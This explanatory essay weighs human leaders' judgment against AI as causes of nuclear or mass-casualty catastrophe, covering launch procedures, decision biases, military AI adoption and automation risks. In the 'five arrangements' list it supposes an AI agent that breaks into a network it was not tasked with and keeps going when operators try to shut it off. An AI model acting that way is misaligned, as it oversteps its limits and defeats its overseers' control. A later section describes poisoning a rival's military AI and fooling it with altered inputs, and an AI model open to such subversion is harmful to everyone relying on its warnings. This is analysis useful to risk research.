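# Human decisions and AI as sources of near-term catastrophe: which is the greater risk, and how to compare them

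## What is being compared, and who decides today

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills millions of people or more, with human extinction as the extreme case. For decades, the usual explanation of how such an event could happen within a few years was that a political leader would order the use of nuclear weapons. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now another possible cause. AI systems help armed forces sort intelligence and find targets, and some analysts think that these systems, or more capable ones outside the military, have become the greater danger. Others think human decisions are still the greater danger, and a third group worries mainly about people who rely too heavily on AI.

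The question "Human or AI?" can mean who erred, who decided, or what caused the harm. Suppose an AI program that screens satellite data falsely reports a missile attack, officers pass the report on, and a president orders retaliation. If the question is who erred, the blame falls first on the program and then on the officers. If it is who decided, the blame falls on the president. The cause is harder to identify because it depends on what would have happened otherwise, such as whether an older warning system would have raised the same alarm, or whether a president with an hour to think would have waited. Analysts use the term marginal risk for the change in total risk from adding or removing one factor, and on that reading they must describe the alternative before they can assign blame.

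The threshold of millions leaves out some terrible events. *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher's explainer for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the yield of today's American warheads as about 8 to 475 kilotons, compared with 16 and 21 for the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. One small weapon used on a battlefield might kill far fewer people than the threshold and matter mostly because of what followed. A large exchange would far exceed it. Richard Nixon told a group of congressmen in 1973 that he could pick up a telephone and "in 25 minutes, 70 million people will be dead". Near term means roughly the next ten years. Today's command arrangements will still matter in that period, though arsenals and AI systems could both change a great deal.

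### From warning to launch

The American launch procedure is the best documented. In its most hurried form, it starts with infrared satellites that watch for missile launches worldwide and ground radars that track whatever is approaching. These sensors belong to a network of perhaps 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The military then assesses whether an attack is really under way by comparing two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so that a fault in one kind of sensor is not mistaken for an attack.

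If the warning holds up, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's most senior military officer) and other military leaders, who describe the attack and the options. An aide who stays close to the president carries a briefcase, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared strike plans. The president can pick one of these plans or, if there is time, ask Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, to draw up another.

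*The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), which compares launch procedures in nine countries, describes how the order is then verified and carried out. The president carries a card with identification codes. An officer at the Pentagon issues a challenge and the president gives the matching response, which confirms only the president's identity. The Pentagon converts the order into a message of about 150 characters that contains the chosen plan, its timing and the codes that unlock missiles and warheads. For land-based missiles, four officers in two separate launch capsules normally turn their keys together. On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer must each enter a combination to open the safe that holds the firing key, and four people take part in the launch.

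A missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). If the president wants to fire before the attack damages American weapons and command posts, everything from detection to launch has to happen in that time. Some analysts estimate that this leaves the president less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose.

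No rule requires the president to decide that fast. American submarines could survive a first strike and retaliate later, and Dumbacher notes that current policy lets a president "ride out" an attack before responding. The United States has also never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so a president could order a strike with no warning of an incoming attack, in the middle of a conventional war and after hours or days of discussion. The ten-minute figure applies only to decisions made after such a warning, which dominate debate about automation.

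### Who can give the order

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, has written that officers must follow orders that are legal and come from competent authority. The Congressional Research Service judges that doubts about legality would be more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. The role of the secretary of defense is uncertain. Lewis and Tertrais found officials who place the secretary in the chain of command, while William Perry, a former secretary, says that the order can bypass the secretary, who cannot stop it in any case.

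These rules are a compromise between two aims, that the weapons always fire when the rightful authority orders it and that they never fire otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma. Lower in the chain of command, two-person rules serve the second aim by making it hard for a rogue officer to launch. There is no equivalent at the top of the American system. The restraints on a president are mostly informal, including the nuclear taboo, the shared sense that using these weapons is unacceptable whatever the military advantage.

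Russia's president also makes the decision, according to the country's published nuclear doctrine (Russian Federation, 2024). The doctrine lists "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions for nuclear use, so Moscow too keeps open the option of firing before warheads land. But Lewis and Tertrais write that the president prepares the authorization together with the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. The president and the minister each have a communications briefcase, the Cheget, and the chief probably has one as well. The General Staff holds the launch codes and sends the order to the units. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?*, the system prevents any one person from issuing the command, but it is unclear whether all three leaders must agree. An analysis in War on the Rocks nonetheless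 groups Russia with France as closest to the American model.

Russia also has a last-resort system, called Perimetr. Once someone has switched it on, officers can send the launch order using rockets that carry communications equipment, but only after nuclear detonations on Russian soil are confirmed and all contact with the leadership is lost.

Much less is public about China. A Chinese military text from 2004 suggests that the authority to launch lies with the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that oversees the armed forces, or perhaps with its chairman alone. The chairman is Xi Jinping, and a US Air Force think tank concluded that he holds the ultimate authority, according to The Washington Times (2024). China may differ more from the other two countries in how it stores its warheads. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates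 that China has about 620 warheads and keeps nearly all of them apart from their launchers, with possible exceptions on submarines and during exercises. The military would therefore have to receive and fit most of the warheads before it could launch them.

This may not last. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, many of them at higher readiness. China is also developing an "early warning counterstrike" posture, in which it would fire on warning of an attack. The Jamestown Foundation, a research group in Washington, considers automated retaliation unlikely but finds Chinese interest in using AI to tell real alarms from false ones. It also raises the concern that optimism about AI could weaken the practice of cross-checking different kinds of sensors.

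### Where AI sits in military work

A large language model is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text and produces text in response to a question or instruction. When connected to other software, it can work as an agent that searches databases, writes and runs programs, and continues to the next step without a new instruction each time. Language models are neural networks, which learn patterns from data. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, contrasts them with older rule-based software, which follows the same logic every time. With a neural network, people often cannot work out how it reached its answer or get the same answer twice.

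Most military AI is decision support: the software gathers, ranks or recommends, and a person decides. In the United States its spread became a matter of explicit policy on 9 January 2026, when the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's current name for itself, adopted its AI Acceleration Strategy. In a six-page memorandum Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and set up seven projects:

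- Swarm Forge, to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI
- Agent Network, to develop agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it)
- Ender's Foundry, to improve simulations
- Open Arsenal, to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years"
- Project Grant, to replace static deterrence with what Hegseth calls "dynamic pressure"
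- GenAI.mil, to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models
- Enterprise Agents, to automate office work

In the memorandum, Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and a monthly board can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Suppliers' contracts must permit "any lawful use". He holds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system's behavior matches what people intend. The public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but there are also classified annexes. The office carrying out the strategy has since become the Super Intelligence Office, and Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that outside experts want it to publish more about its work, as its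 predecessor did.

Targeting offers the clearest numbers. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources for commanders and speeds up target selection. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. A senior Pentagon official said that it helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Planning is moving the same way. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, describes software agents for commanders who need alternatives quickly.

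AI has had less success in intelligence analysis. Paul Damchik, a technical adviser to Army intelligence, said in November 2026 that automatic target recognition had "really earned its place" but that automated analysis "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). He credited AI with speeding up research and database queries. Analysts evidently use chatbots, whether or not the result counts as analysis.

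Dumbacher finds that most current upgrades to the American nuclear system replace analog equipment with digital and do not necessarily add machine learning. The likely exceptions are planning, merging intelligence data, and early warning. Lin (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, divides nuclear command into five functions and asks of each, among other things, whether a person has enough time to review an AI system's output.

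| Function | What it covers | Time for a person to review? |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Keeping the weapons safe and under control in peace and crisis | Yes |
| Situation monitoring | Round-the-clock watch on adversaries, world events and one's own forces | Yes |
| Planning | Writing and updating plans for deployment or use | Yes |
| Decision-making | Assessment and consultation about using or moving the weapons | No |
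| Force direction | Preparing, authenticating and sending orders | No |

Lin offers these ratings as a first sketch. The "yes" for situation monitoring seems generous for early warning, where a missile's flight may last half an hour or less. Lin also argues that nobody can isolate nuclear command from AI used elsewhere, because nuclear command draws on conventional forces, commercial satellites and the news leaders read.

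### Five arrangements of people and machines

Arguments about AI and catastrophe often fail to distinguish between situations that differ in who chooses the harmful act and why. Five arrangements cover most of them.

1. A person decides unaided. Sensors and ordinary computers may supply facts, but no AI system interprets them or recommends a course. The American decision to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki is the plain example.
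2. A person decides with AI advice. During the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship after an analyst's chatbot misidentified its cargo, according to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. The characteristic weakness here is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.
3. A machine decides by delegation. People give it the authority to act and take no further decision themselves. A fully automated "Dead Hand", which would have launched Russia's retaliation with no officer involved, is the extreme case; Lewis and Tertrais describe it as an idea from the 1980s that never became a working system.
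4. A person uses AI to do deliberate harm. Schuler also reports that an Iran-linked actor used Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model, to track American warships and build targeting material, until Anthropic stopped it.
5. An AI acts against its operators' intentions. Imagine an agent with orders to test the defenses of one computer network that breaks into a different one. If it also keeps going when its operators try to shut it off, that is loss of control.

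Real cases blur these distinctions, especially the one between advice and delegation. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down several friendly aircraft although, as Messmer points out, human operators were in the loop. A person formally made the decision, but with only seconds to act, the machine's assessment alone may have determined the outcome. Governments, including the American one, have promised to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, but Lin asks what that would mean for a president whose only information came from screens run by a language model. Whether people or machines look more dangerous depends heavily on how one classifies such cases.

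### War games and the escalation ladder

No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war, so the evidence about how one might start is indirect. Some of it comes from close calls, events that could have led to nuclear use or war but did not. Much of the rest comes from war games, simulated crises in which players act as decision-makers and choose actions turn by turn. The players may be officials, students, members of the public or language models. When a language model plays, a researcher gives it a description of the crisis and a list of possible actions, records its choice, updates the situation and asks it to choose again.

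To compare the choices, researchers often use an escalation ladder, a ranked list of actions that runs from concessions through threats and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. The American strategist Herman Kahn drew up the best-known version in the 1960s, with 44 rungs. Escalation is a move to a more violent or more threatening rung. Researchers can use the ranking to compare how far players escalated and how soon they reached a given rung. They cannot use it to work out how likely a government would be to make the same choice, because the players, human or machine, know or may suspect that nobody will die.

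## The case that human decisions are the greater danger

People decided to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and under present arrangements a person would make the next such decision too. Some analysts conclude that human judgment is the most urgent source of catastrophic risk. Their argument has four premises:

1. People hold the weapons and the authority to use them.
2. Human judgment fails in known ways under stress.
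3. Every new crisis gives those failures another chance to cause a disaster.
4. No machine now holds comparable power.

On this view, a person's decision is more likely to cause a catastrophe over the next ten years than anything an AI system does by itself.

Several writers have made parts of this case. Post, Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, start from President Trump's answer when The New York Times asked what could constrain his power abroad: "My own morality. My own mind." They call the answer blunt but typical, arguing that American restraint has always depended on presidents staying calm. Post, a naval officer, used to train the people at Strategic Command who advise on nuclear strikes. The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) calls bias a "critical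 yet under-addressed factor".

These writers say little about whether AI is worse, but the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks doom from AI is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). He also thinks that any estimate is a wild guess.

### Authority and power

People control nuclear weapons, so the argument that human decisions are the greater danger is true by definition if it only concerns who gives the order. To make a substantive claim, its defenders have to show that human judgment adds risk compared with compulsory consultation, a slower procedure or a machine.

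The claim that no machine holds comparable power is also true of formal authority. No government has announced that an AI system may launch nuclear weapons, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that no political leader would give that decision away. AI's influence is harder to measure, since software already helps to choose conventional targets. The claim also describes the present, while the conclusion drawn from it covers ten years. In that time governments could delegate more authority to AI, or AI systems could acquire dangerous capabilities that nobody meant to give them, so the claim supports a forecast for 2027 much better than one for 2036.

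### Misreading an adversary

Most of the evidence concerns the second premise, that judgment fails in known ways. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of how governments misread each other. He argued that leaders fit new information into beliefs they already hold. He drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people a series of playing cards, some with the suit colors reversed. People found the altered cards harder to recognize and sometimes took them for normal ones. Once a first guess had been even slightly confirmed, almost nothing could change it.

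Training changes what people expect to see, but it may not make them more accurate. In another experiment Jervis cites, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. He suggested that leaders and their advisers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are.

The Korean War shows how one such mistake can lead to another. In 1950, as American troops moved toward the Yalu River on the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. According to *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988), when China did intervene, American leaders reasoned that it had had no cause for alarm, so its motive must have been unremitting hostility.

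Jervis thought suspicion was sometimes justified. A government that wrongly distrusts a peaceful rival ends up in an arms race, while one that wrongly trusts an aggressor may lose a war. If the second error is ten times as bad as the first, suspicion is the better policy whenever the chance that the rival is an aggressor exceeds one in eleven. Nuclear weapons change this calculation because unfounded suspicion can now also end in a ruinous war.

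Jervis was also cautious about saying that misperception causes war. Scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relations, so they know little about whether governments at peace see each other any more accurately. He thought the Second World War would have happened even if both sides had understood each other, but that the leaders of 1914 might well have held back if they had foreseen four years of fighting.

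He also found it hard to see how misperception alone could start a nuclear war. He compared the situation to the game of chicken, in which every outcome, including surrender, is better than a collision. A leader who is minimally rational and still free to choose can back down at the last moment. So war also requires something else, such as an irreversible commitment, or a belief that war is coming anyway and that striking first will limit the damage. An exaggerated view of the enemy's hostility does the most harm when it feeds that belief, especially if a warning leaves only minutes to question it.

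### Advisers who agree too easily

Advisers ought to catch a leader's errors, but they did not before the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. The psychologist Irving Janis studied that case in *Groupthink*. He used the word for what happens when members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop assessing the alternatives realistically.

Irving Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink: a feeling of invulnerability, shared excuses for ignoring warnings, unquestioned belief in the group's morality, stereotypes of the enemy, pressure on dissenters, self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, and "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the leader. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, objected to the Bay of Pigs invasion in a memorandum but barely spoke up in the meetings. When Kennedy polled the group at the most important meeting,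 he did not call on Schlesinger. The president's brother Robert later told Schlesinger to stop pushing his objections.

Janis's theory of groupthink has not done especially well in tests, and Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) described its empirical support as "at best, mixed". Records released since Janis wrote suggest that Kennedy, and later Lyndon Johnson over Vietnam, judged their options mainly by the political losses they might suffer. This evidence weakens groupthink as an explanation for their decisions, but it doesn't make those decisions look any safer.

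Leaders can also avoid dissent by excluding advisers who disagree with them. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, McDermott (2026) recalls that President Carter grew tired of Secretary of State Cyrus Vance's opposition to a hostage rescue in Iran in 1980, and held the decisive meetings when Vance was away. She expects worse from "personalist" regimes, where power rests with one ruler who prizes loyalty over competence. Her example is Vladimir Putin's expectation that the invasion of Ukraine would take three days. McDermott also cites Jeffrey Friedman's 2025 study of some 2,000 national security officials as evidence that professionals are prone to overconfidence too.

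### Large numbers, anger and the lesser evil

A leader might perceive the enemy correctly, hear every objection and still fail to grasp what a strike would do. One reason is what the psychologist Paul Slovic calls psychic numbing, in which people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of deaths. In a 1997 experiment, Slovic and colleagues asked people to judge aid that would save 4,500 refugees in a camp. Participants valued the aid more when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. Post, Slovic and McDermott imagine a president who must personally kill one civilian in the room to obtain the launch codes, a death that would feel more real than the millions to follow.

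Slovic also studied the prominence effect, the tendency to choose the option that does best on the value that is easiest to defend. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic tested it in 1988 with two road safety programs. One would leave 500 casualties a year and cost $55 million; the other would leave 570 and cost $12 million. When people were asked to choose, 67 percent took the first. A separate group saw the same table with one cost missing and filled in the figure that would make the programs equally attractive. Only 4 percent gave answers implying that the first was worth its price. People favor safety over other values when choosing because it is the easiest to justify.

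McDermott argues that leaders give the most weight to protecting their own citizens, which can make almost any number of foreign deaths look justified. Killing civilians can also look more justified when compared with something worse. Post, Slovic and McDermott report that, in a fictional war with Iran, 37.4 percent of respondents changed their preference when a strike killing 100,000 civilians appeared next to one killing two million. Anger may have a similar effect, because angry people judge risks to be lower. In the same research, 89 percent of a military sample expected to feel high levels of anger after a major attack on the United States, while 29 percent expected to feel high levels of fear.

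These are answers to hypothetical questions, and presidents have briefings and experience that respondents lack. Post, Slovic and McDermott reply that presidents have the same kind of brain as everyone else and that expertise does not make them immune. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a president facing an attack. The prominence effect could even favor restraint, if the value a leader finds easiest to defend is never using a nuclear weapon.

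### Inconsistency, fatigue and drink

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish bias, which is error in a consistent direction, from noise, which is unwanted variation between judgments that ought to agree. They asked underwriters at an insurance company to price the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by around 10 percent, but the typical difference was 55 percent. The book also revisits a study in which 208 American federal judges considered 16 hypothetical cases. The judges unanimously chose imprisonment in only three.

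For judgments that have a correct numerical answer, the relation is exact:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

When several people judge independently, the noise in their average falls with the square root of their number, so averaging four judgments halves the noise but leaves any bias they share. An American president's decision whether to launch nuclear weapons is a single judgment, so its noise isn't reduced by averaging.

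Noise, or variation in how different leaders would decide in the same crisis, does not necessarily make war more likely, since some leaders will be more cautious than average and others less so. If the average probability of launching stays the same, more variation does not change the risk from a randomly chosen leader in a single crisis, but it does make it harder to predict from one leader's restraint what the next will do.

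The same person's judgment also varies over time. Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid reported in 1997 that people who had been awake for 17 hours did about as badly at steering a cursor, a test of coordination, as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent. Leaders in a crisis also lose sleep, though deciding whether to launch a nuclear attack is very different from steering a cursor. Some leaders have been more seriously impaired. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister during the Suez crisis of 1956, was ill and taking amphetamines. In October 1973, during a war in the Middle East, Henry Kissinger told an aide that President Nixon had been "loaded" when Kissinger last spoke to him.

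Historians cannot show that drugs or alcohol changed the outcome in either case, but there is a clear gap in the safeguards. The American military screens people who handle nuclear weapons for alcohol abuse and other signs of unreliability, and removes those who fail, while no such program covers the president.

### Whether the failures recur

A small risk adds up when it recurs. Suppose, for illustration, that each serious crisis carries a 1 percent chance of nuclear use. Over ten crises, the chance of at least one use is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. If governments instead learn from each crisis, so that each carries half the risk of the one before, the total chance stays below 2 percent however many crises follow.

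McDermott gives reasons to expect that people learn little from nuclear confrontations. Weather forecasters become good at predicting rain because they make frequent forecasts and soon find out whether they were right. Nuclear confrontations are rare, each looks unlike the last, and people tend to dismiss a failed prediction as a one-off. Leaders also leave office and take their experience with them. Governments can retain some lessons as procedures or direct lines of communication, so assuming they learn nothing is too pessimistic. The total risk depends heavily on how much they retain.

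### Biological and chemical weapons

Human decisions have created other dangers on this scale. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons. Within about two years Soviet leaders had set up Biopreparat, a civilian organization that served as cover for a large secret weapons program. Participants later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too, although Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the weapons program continued.

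The Soviet case fits Jervis's account of exaggerated hostility much better than it fits the usual emphasis on stress. Officials kept the program going for nearly two decades through routine planning, without the pressure of a crisis, so better procedures for moments of panic would have had no effect on it.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement with no state backing, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had preached that a final war was coming and ordered the attack when he expected police raids. The movement had also tried to use biological weapons and failed.

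The death toll in both cases was far below a million. But they show that people other than the few leaders with nuclear arsenals can attempt mass killing, and that some will. Aum lacked competence. If an AI system gave a similar group that competence, the decision to attack would still be human, but the added risk would come from the AI.

### Would rules do better?

The best evidence that something can outperform human judgment comes from psychology and medicine. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical judgment, in which an expert weighs the facts mentally to make a prediction, with statistical judgment, in which a fixed formula combines the same kind of information. He found that the formulas nearly always did at least as well as the experts. In his 1996 preface, reproduced in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl reported that later studies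 overwhelmingly supported this finding.

William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and experts in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two were close. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate. One advantage of a formula is that it has no noise, because it always gives the same answer to the same facts.

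Doctors diagnosing physical illness come out of the comparison better. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, examined 31 studies with 46 comparisons between rules and doctors:

| Missed diagnoses | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Rule missed fewer | 2 |
| About the same | 36 |
| Rule missed more | 8 |

In both comparisons where the rule missed fewer cases than the doctors, it also raised more false alarms, so no rule beat the doctors on both counts. Most of the studies had weaknesses, some of which probably favored the rules. Sanders and colleagues suspect that rules and doctors differed mainly in how much evidence they required before diagnosing a disease. Designers of missile warning systems face the same trade-off. Making a system less likely to miss an attack generally makes false alarms more likely, and no one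 can determine from statistics which error is worse.

A more basic objection is that there are no outcomes from nuclear crises to learn from. A medical formula gets its weights from patients whose diagnosis doctors later confirmed. No comparable record of nuclear decisions exists, and when a leader holds back and no war follows, nobody can observe what a strike would have caused. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that formulas can work well even with equal weights, which need no fitting, but he could show this only because he had outcomes to check them against.

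Meehl himself pointed to another weakness of formulas. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but fail in the week he breaks his leg. Nuclear crises may consist largely of unusual events like this, which a formula doesn't account for.

The research does not show that a machine should make the launch decision, and leading scholars who stress human fallibility do not want one to. Software does not get drunk or tired, so McDermott goes too far in arguing that AI "simply replicates human errors at scale". Still, Meehl's evidence concerns simple fixed formulas, whose main advantage is consistency, whereas a language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. McDermott prefers rules for the process, such as a rehearsed checklist that requires a leader to state the critical values and consider alternatives before authorizing a launch. Post,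 Slovic and McDermott would add vivid accounts of the consequences, required dissent, and a rule that nuclear options always appear beside conventional ones and the option of doing nothing.

### Eighty-one years without nuclear use

The strongest evidence against this view is that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, even though leaders throughout that period were overconfident, badly advised and sometimes drunk. Some of this restraint was clearly deliberate. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, although its main opponents had none and only their allies might have retaliated with them. The Soviet Union also left Afghanistan without using them.

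Defenders of the view reply that the record reflects luck as well as restraint. The number of years without nuclear use is weak evidence that the risk is low. If every year carried the same independent chance p of nuclear use, the chance of 81 years without it would be (1 − p)⁸¹. With p at 1 percent, that is 44 percent, so the actual history would be unsurprising. With p at 3.6 percent, it is still about 5 percent, and the chance of nuclear use in the next decade would be 31 percent. The real risk has surely varied from year to year, which makes the past an even weaker guide. McDermott adds that as the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki fades, so does an emotional safeguard.

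Separating restraint from luck requires examining individual crises to see whether someone with accurate information refused to escalate or events merely happened to turn out well. Capable AI agents have existed for only a few years, so the absence of an AI-caused catastrophe is much weaker evidence of low risk than 81 years without nuclear use.

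## The case that AI is the greater danger

Two separate arguments lead people to think that AI is the greater danger. The first is that militaries are handing parts of their decisions to machines, which may act too fast, repeat one mistake everywhere or be deceived by an enemy. The second is about loss of control, meaning that an AI system could pursue goals its operators did not intend and they could be unable to stop it. Someone could accept the first argument and reject the second, and an AI system could escape control at a company that has never done military work.

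### Speed and the "flash war"

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 10 percent within minutes. Official investigators blamed an automated program that sold in 20 minutes what would normally take hours. High-frequency trading programs, which react in milliseconds, then drove prices down further. Others dispute this account, as Scharre notes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), and in 2015 the Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

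Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, fears a "flash war", in which the two sides' systems react to each other so fast that a small clash grows before anyone can stop it. A faulty system does more damage the more dangerous its task is and the longer people take to correct it. An operator who must approve each shot has a chance to stop a faulty weapon after one mistake, but a fully autonomous weapon could keep firing until it ran out of ammunition.

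Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too quickly, and more than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. War has no regulator that can impose a comparable halt. Defense One (2015) proposed keeping a person in the loop as a "human circuit breaker", but a person on one side can stop only that side's machines. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law warns that without a way to halt every side, human intervention may only delay escalation or make it worse.

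In *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, Johnson (2022) imagines how this might happen between the United States and China after both have rushed AI advisers into service. At 06:30 a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel and sinks it. The American system recommends a show of force, and at 07:25 the White House authorizes an autonomous bomber to fly over the Taiwan Strait. The Chinese system warns of an American attack and advises striking first, which China's leaders approve at 07:50. At 07:55, 85 minutes after the collision, the American system recommends a limited nuclear strike. The exchange that follows kills millions of people.

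In Johnson's story, leaders approve the attacks, so people are still making the decisions, with AI advice. The AI systems present each side's precautions to the other as evidence of an attack, faster than anyone can check it. The story is fiction, so it shows only that such a sequence is conceivable.

The physical world limits how fast a war can go. Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours that missiles might take 20 minutes to arrive, a missile exchange several hours, and a ground invasion at least days. He expects that in perhaps 30 or 40 years, well outside the ten-year period, war will move too fast for people to manage, though he expects this much sooner in cyberspace. AI does not shorten the half hour a missile takes to fly from Russia to the United States, and it could give a president more time by detecting the launch sooner.

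The more plausible near-term danger is indirect. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) describes how a government that fears losing a conventional war within hours might adopt riskier nuclear arrangements, such as launching on warning or authorizing officers in advance to fire. He expects this mainly from governments that doubt their weapons would survive a first strike, because those confident they could retaliate have less reason to hurry. He adds that nuclear planners already allow for even a rapid conventional defeat.

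### One error in many copies

If one officer misjudges a situation, an officer at another base may still judge it correctly, but identical software is likely to fail in the same way under the same conditions. Scharre warns that large numbers of autonomous weapons could fail at once, and Small Wars Journal makes the same point about units that all run the same AI model.

Suppose that each of 100 systems has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. On average, one fails per day, whether or not the failures are connected. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more systems fail on the same day is less than one in a million. If they all come from one shared flaw, there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 fail together. The risk of catastrophe depends on how likely these rare days of many failures are, which the average does not show.

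Shared errors could also weaken the main safeguard against false warnings of nuclear attack, the cross-check between infrared and radar data. If each sensor independently gave a false alarm 1 percent of the time, both would do so together only once in 10,000 cases. But if the same AI model interpreted both sets of data, a flaw in the model could produce two false alarms that appeared to confirm each other. The chance of both occurring together might then be close to 1 percent.

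The Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 show how even rare faults add up. In one case, interference probably created a false missile track. An operator brought the battery to "ready", not realizing or forgetting that it was in automatic mode, and it fired. Its missile hit an American F-18 and killed the pilot. Scharre counts two such shootdowns among the Patriot's 11 engagements in that war, or 18 percent. But 60 deployed batteries and 41,000 allied flights had created millions of opportunities for error, so the chance of a mistake on any one was tiny. Operators stopped the batteries before they hit more aircraft.

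Uniformity also has an advantage, because engineers who find a flaw can correct it in every copy. After the Patriot accidents, the Army changed the system and the training. Human errors aren't fully independent either, since officers share doctrine, training and sometimes a mistaken picture of the enemy. A shared flaw is most dangerous when it first appears in a crisis, when there is no time to repair it.

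### Deception and hidden reasoning

In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held three workshops at which specialists in AI and nuclear security considered the world of 2040. In the resulting paper, Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, describe an AI adviser that has no connection to the launchers but still influences whether a leader escalates. An enemy could subvert it in three ways:

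- hacking the system, or altering data on the way in or out
- poisoning the data from which it learns
- manipulating what it observes once training is over

A country could poison its rival's AI system without breaking into it. It could repeatedly move its missile launchers for exercises until the system learned to treat such movements as harmless, and then move them for an attack. Inputs can also be manipulated more subtly. Researchers have made a program classify images however they chose by altering them too slightly for a person to notice. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that a neural network can make such an error with high confidence, so a confidence score offers little protection.

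A government that believes, even wrongly, that it can hide an attack from its rival's AI may think it can strike without suffering retaliation. Exaggerated faith in AI can also be dangerous. Mobile missile launchers are hard to destroy because they move while a warhead is in flight. RAND calculated that covering just one would take three 475-kiloton warheads arriving within ten minutes. But a country that believed its rival's AI could track all its launchers might fire early for fear of losing them. Geist told the World Economic Forum, for *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war*, that this could give people "itchier trigger fingers" while they were still formally in control.

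People can be deceived too, but they can question an order that makes no sense. They can also question an adviser, though this is harder when the adviser is a neural network. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) contrasts newer systems with the Patriot missile system, which followed rules that engineers could trace after an accident. In Johnson's story, the designers of the two AI advisers cannot explain afterward why either one made its recommendations.

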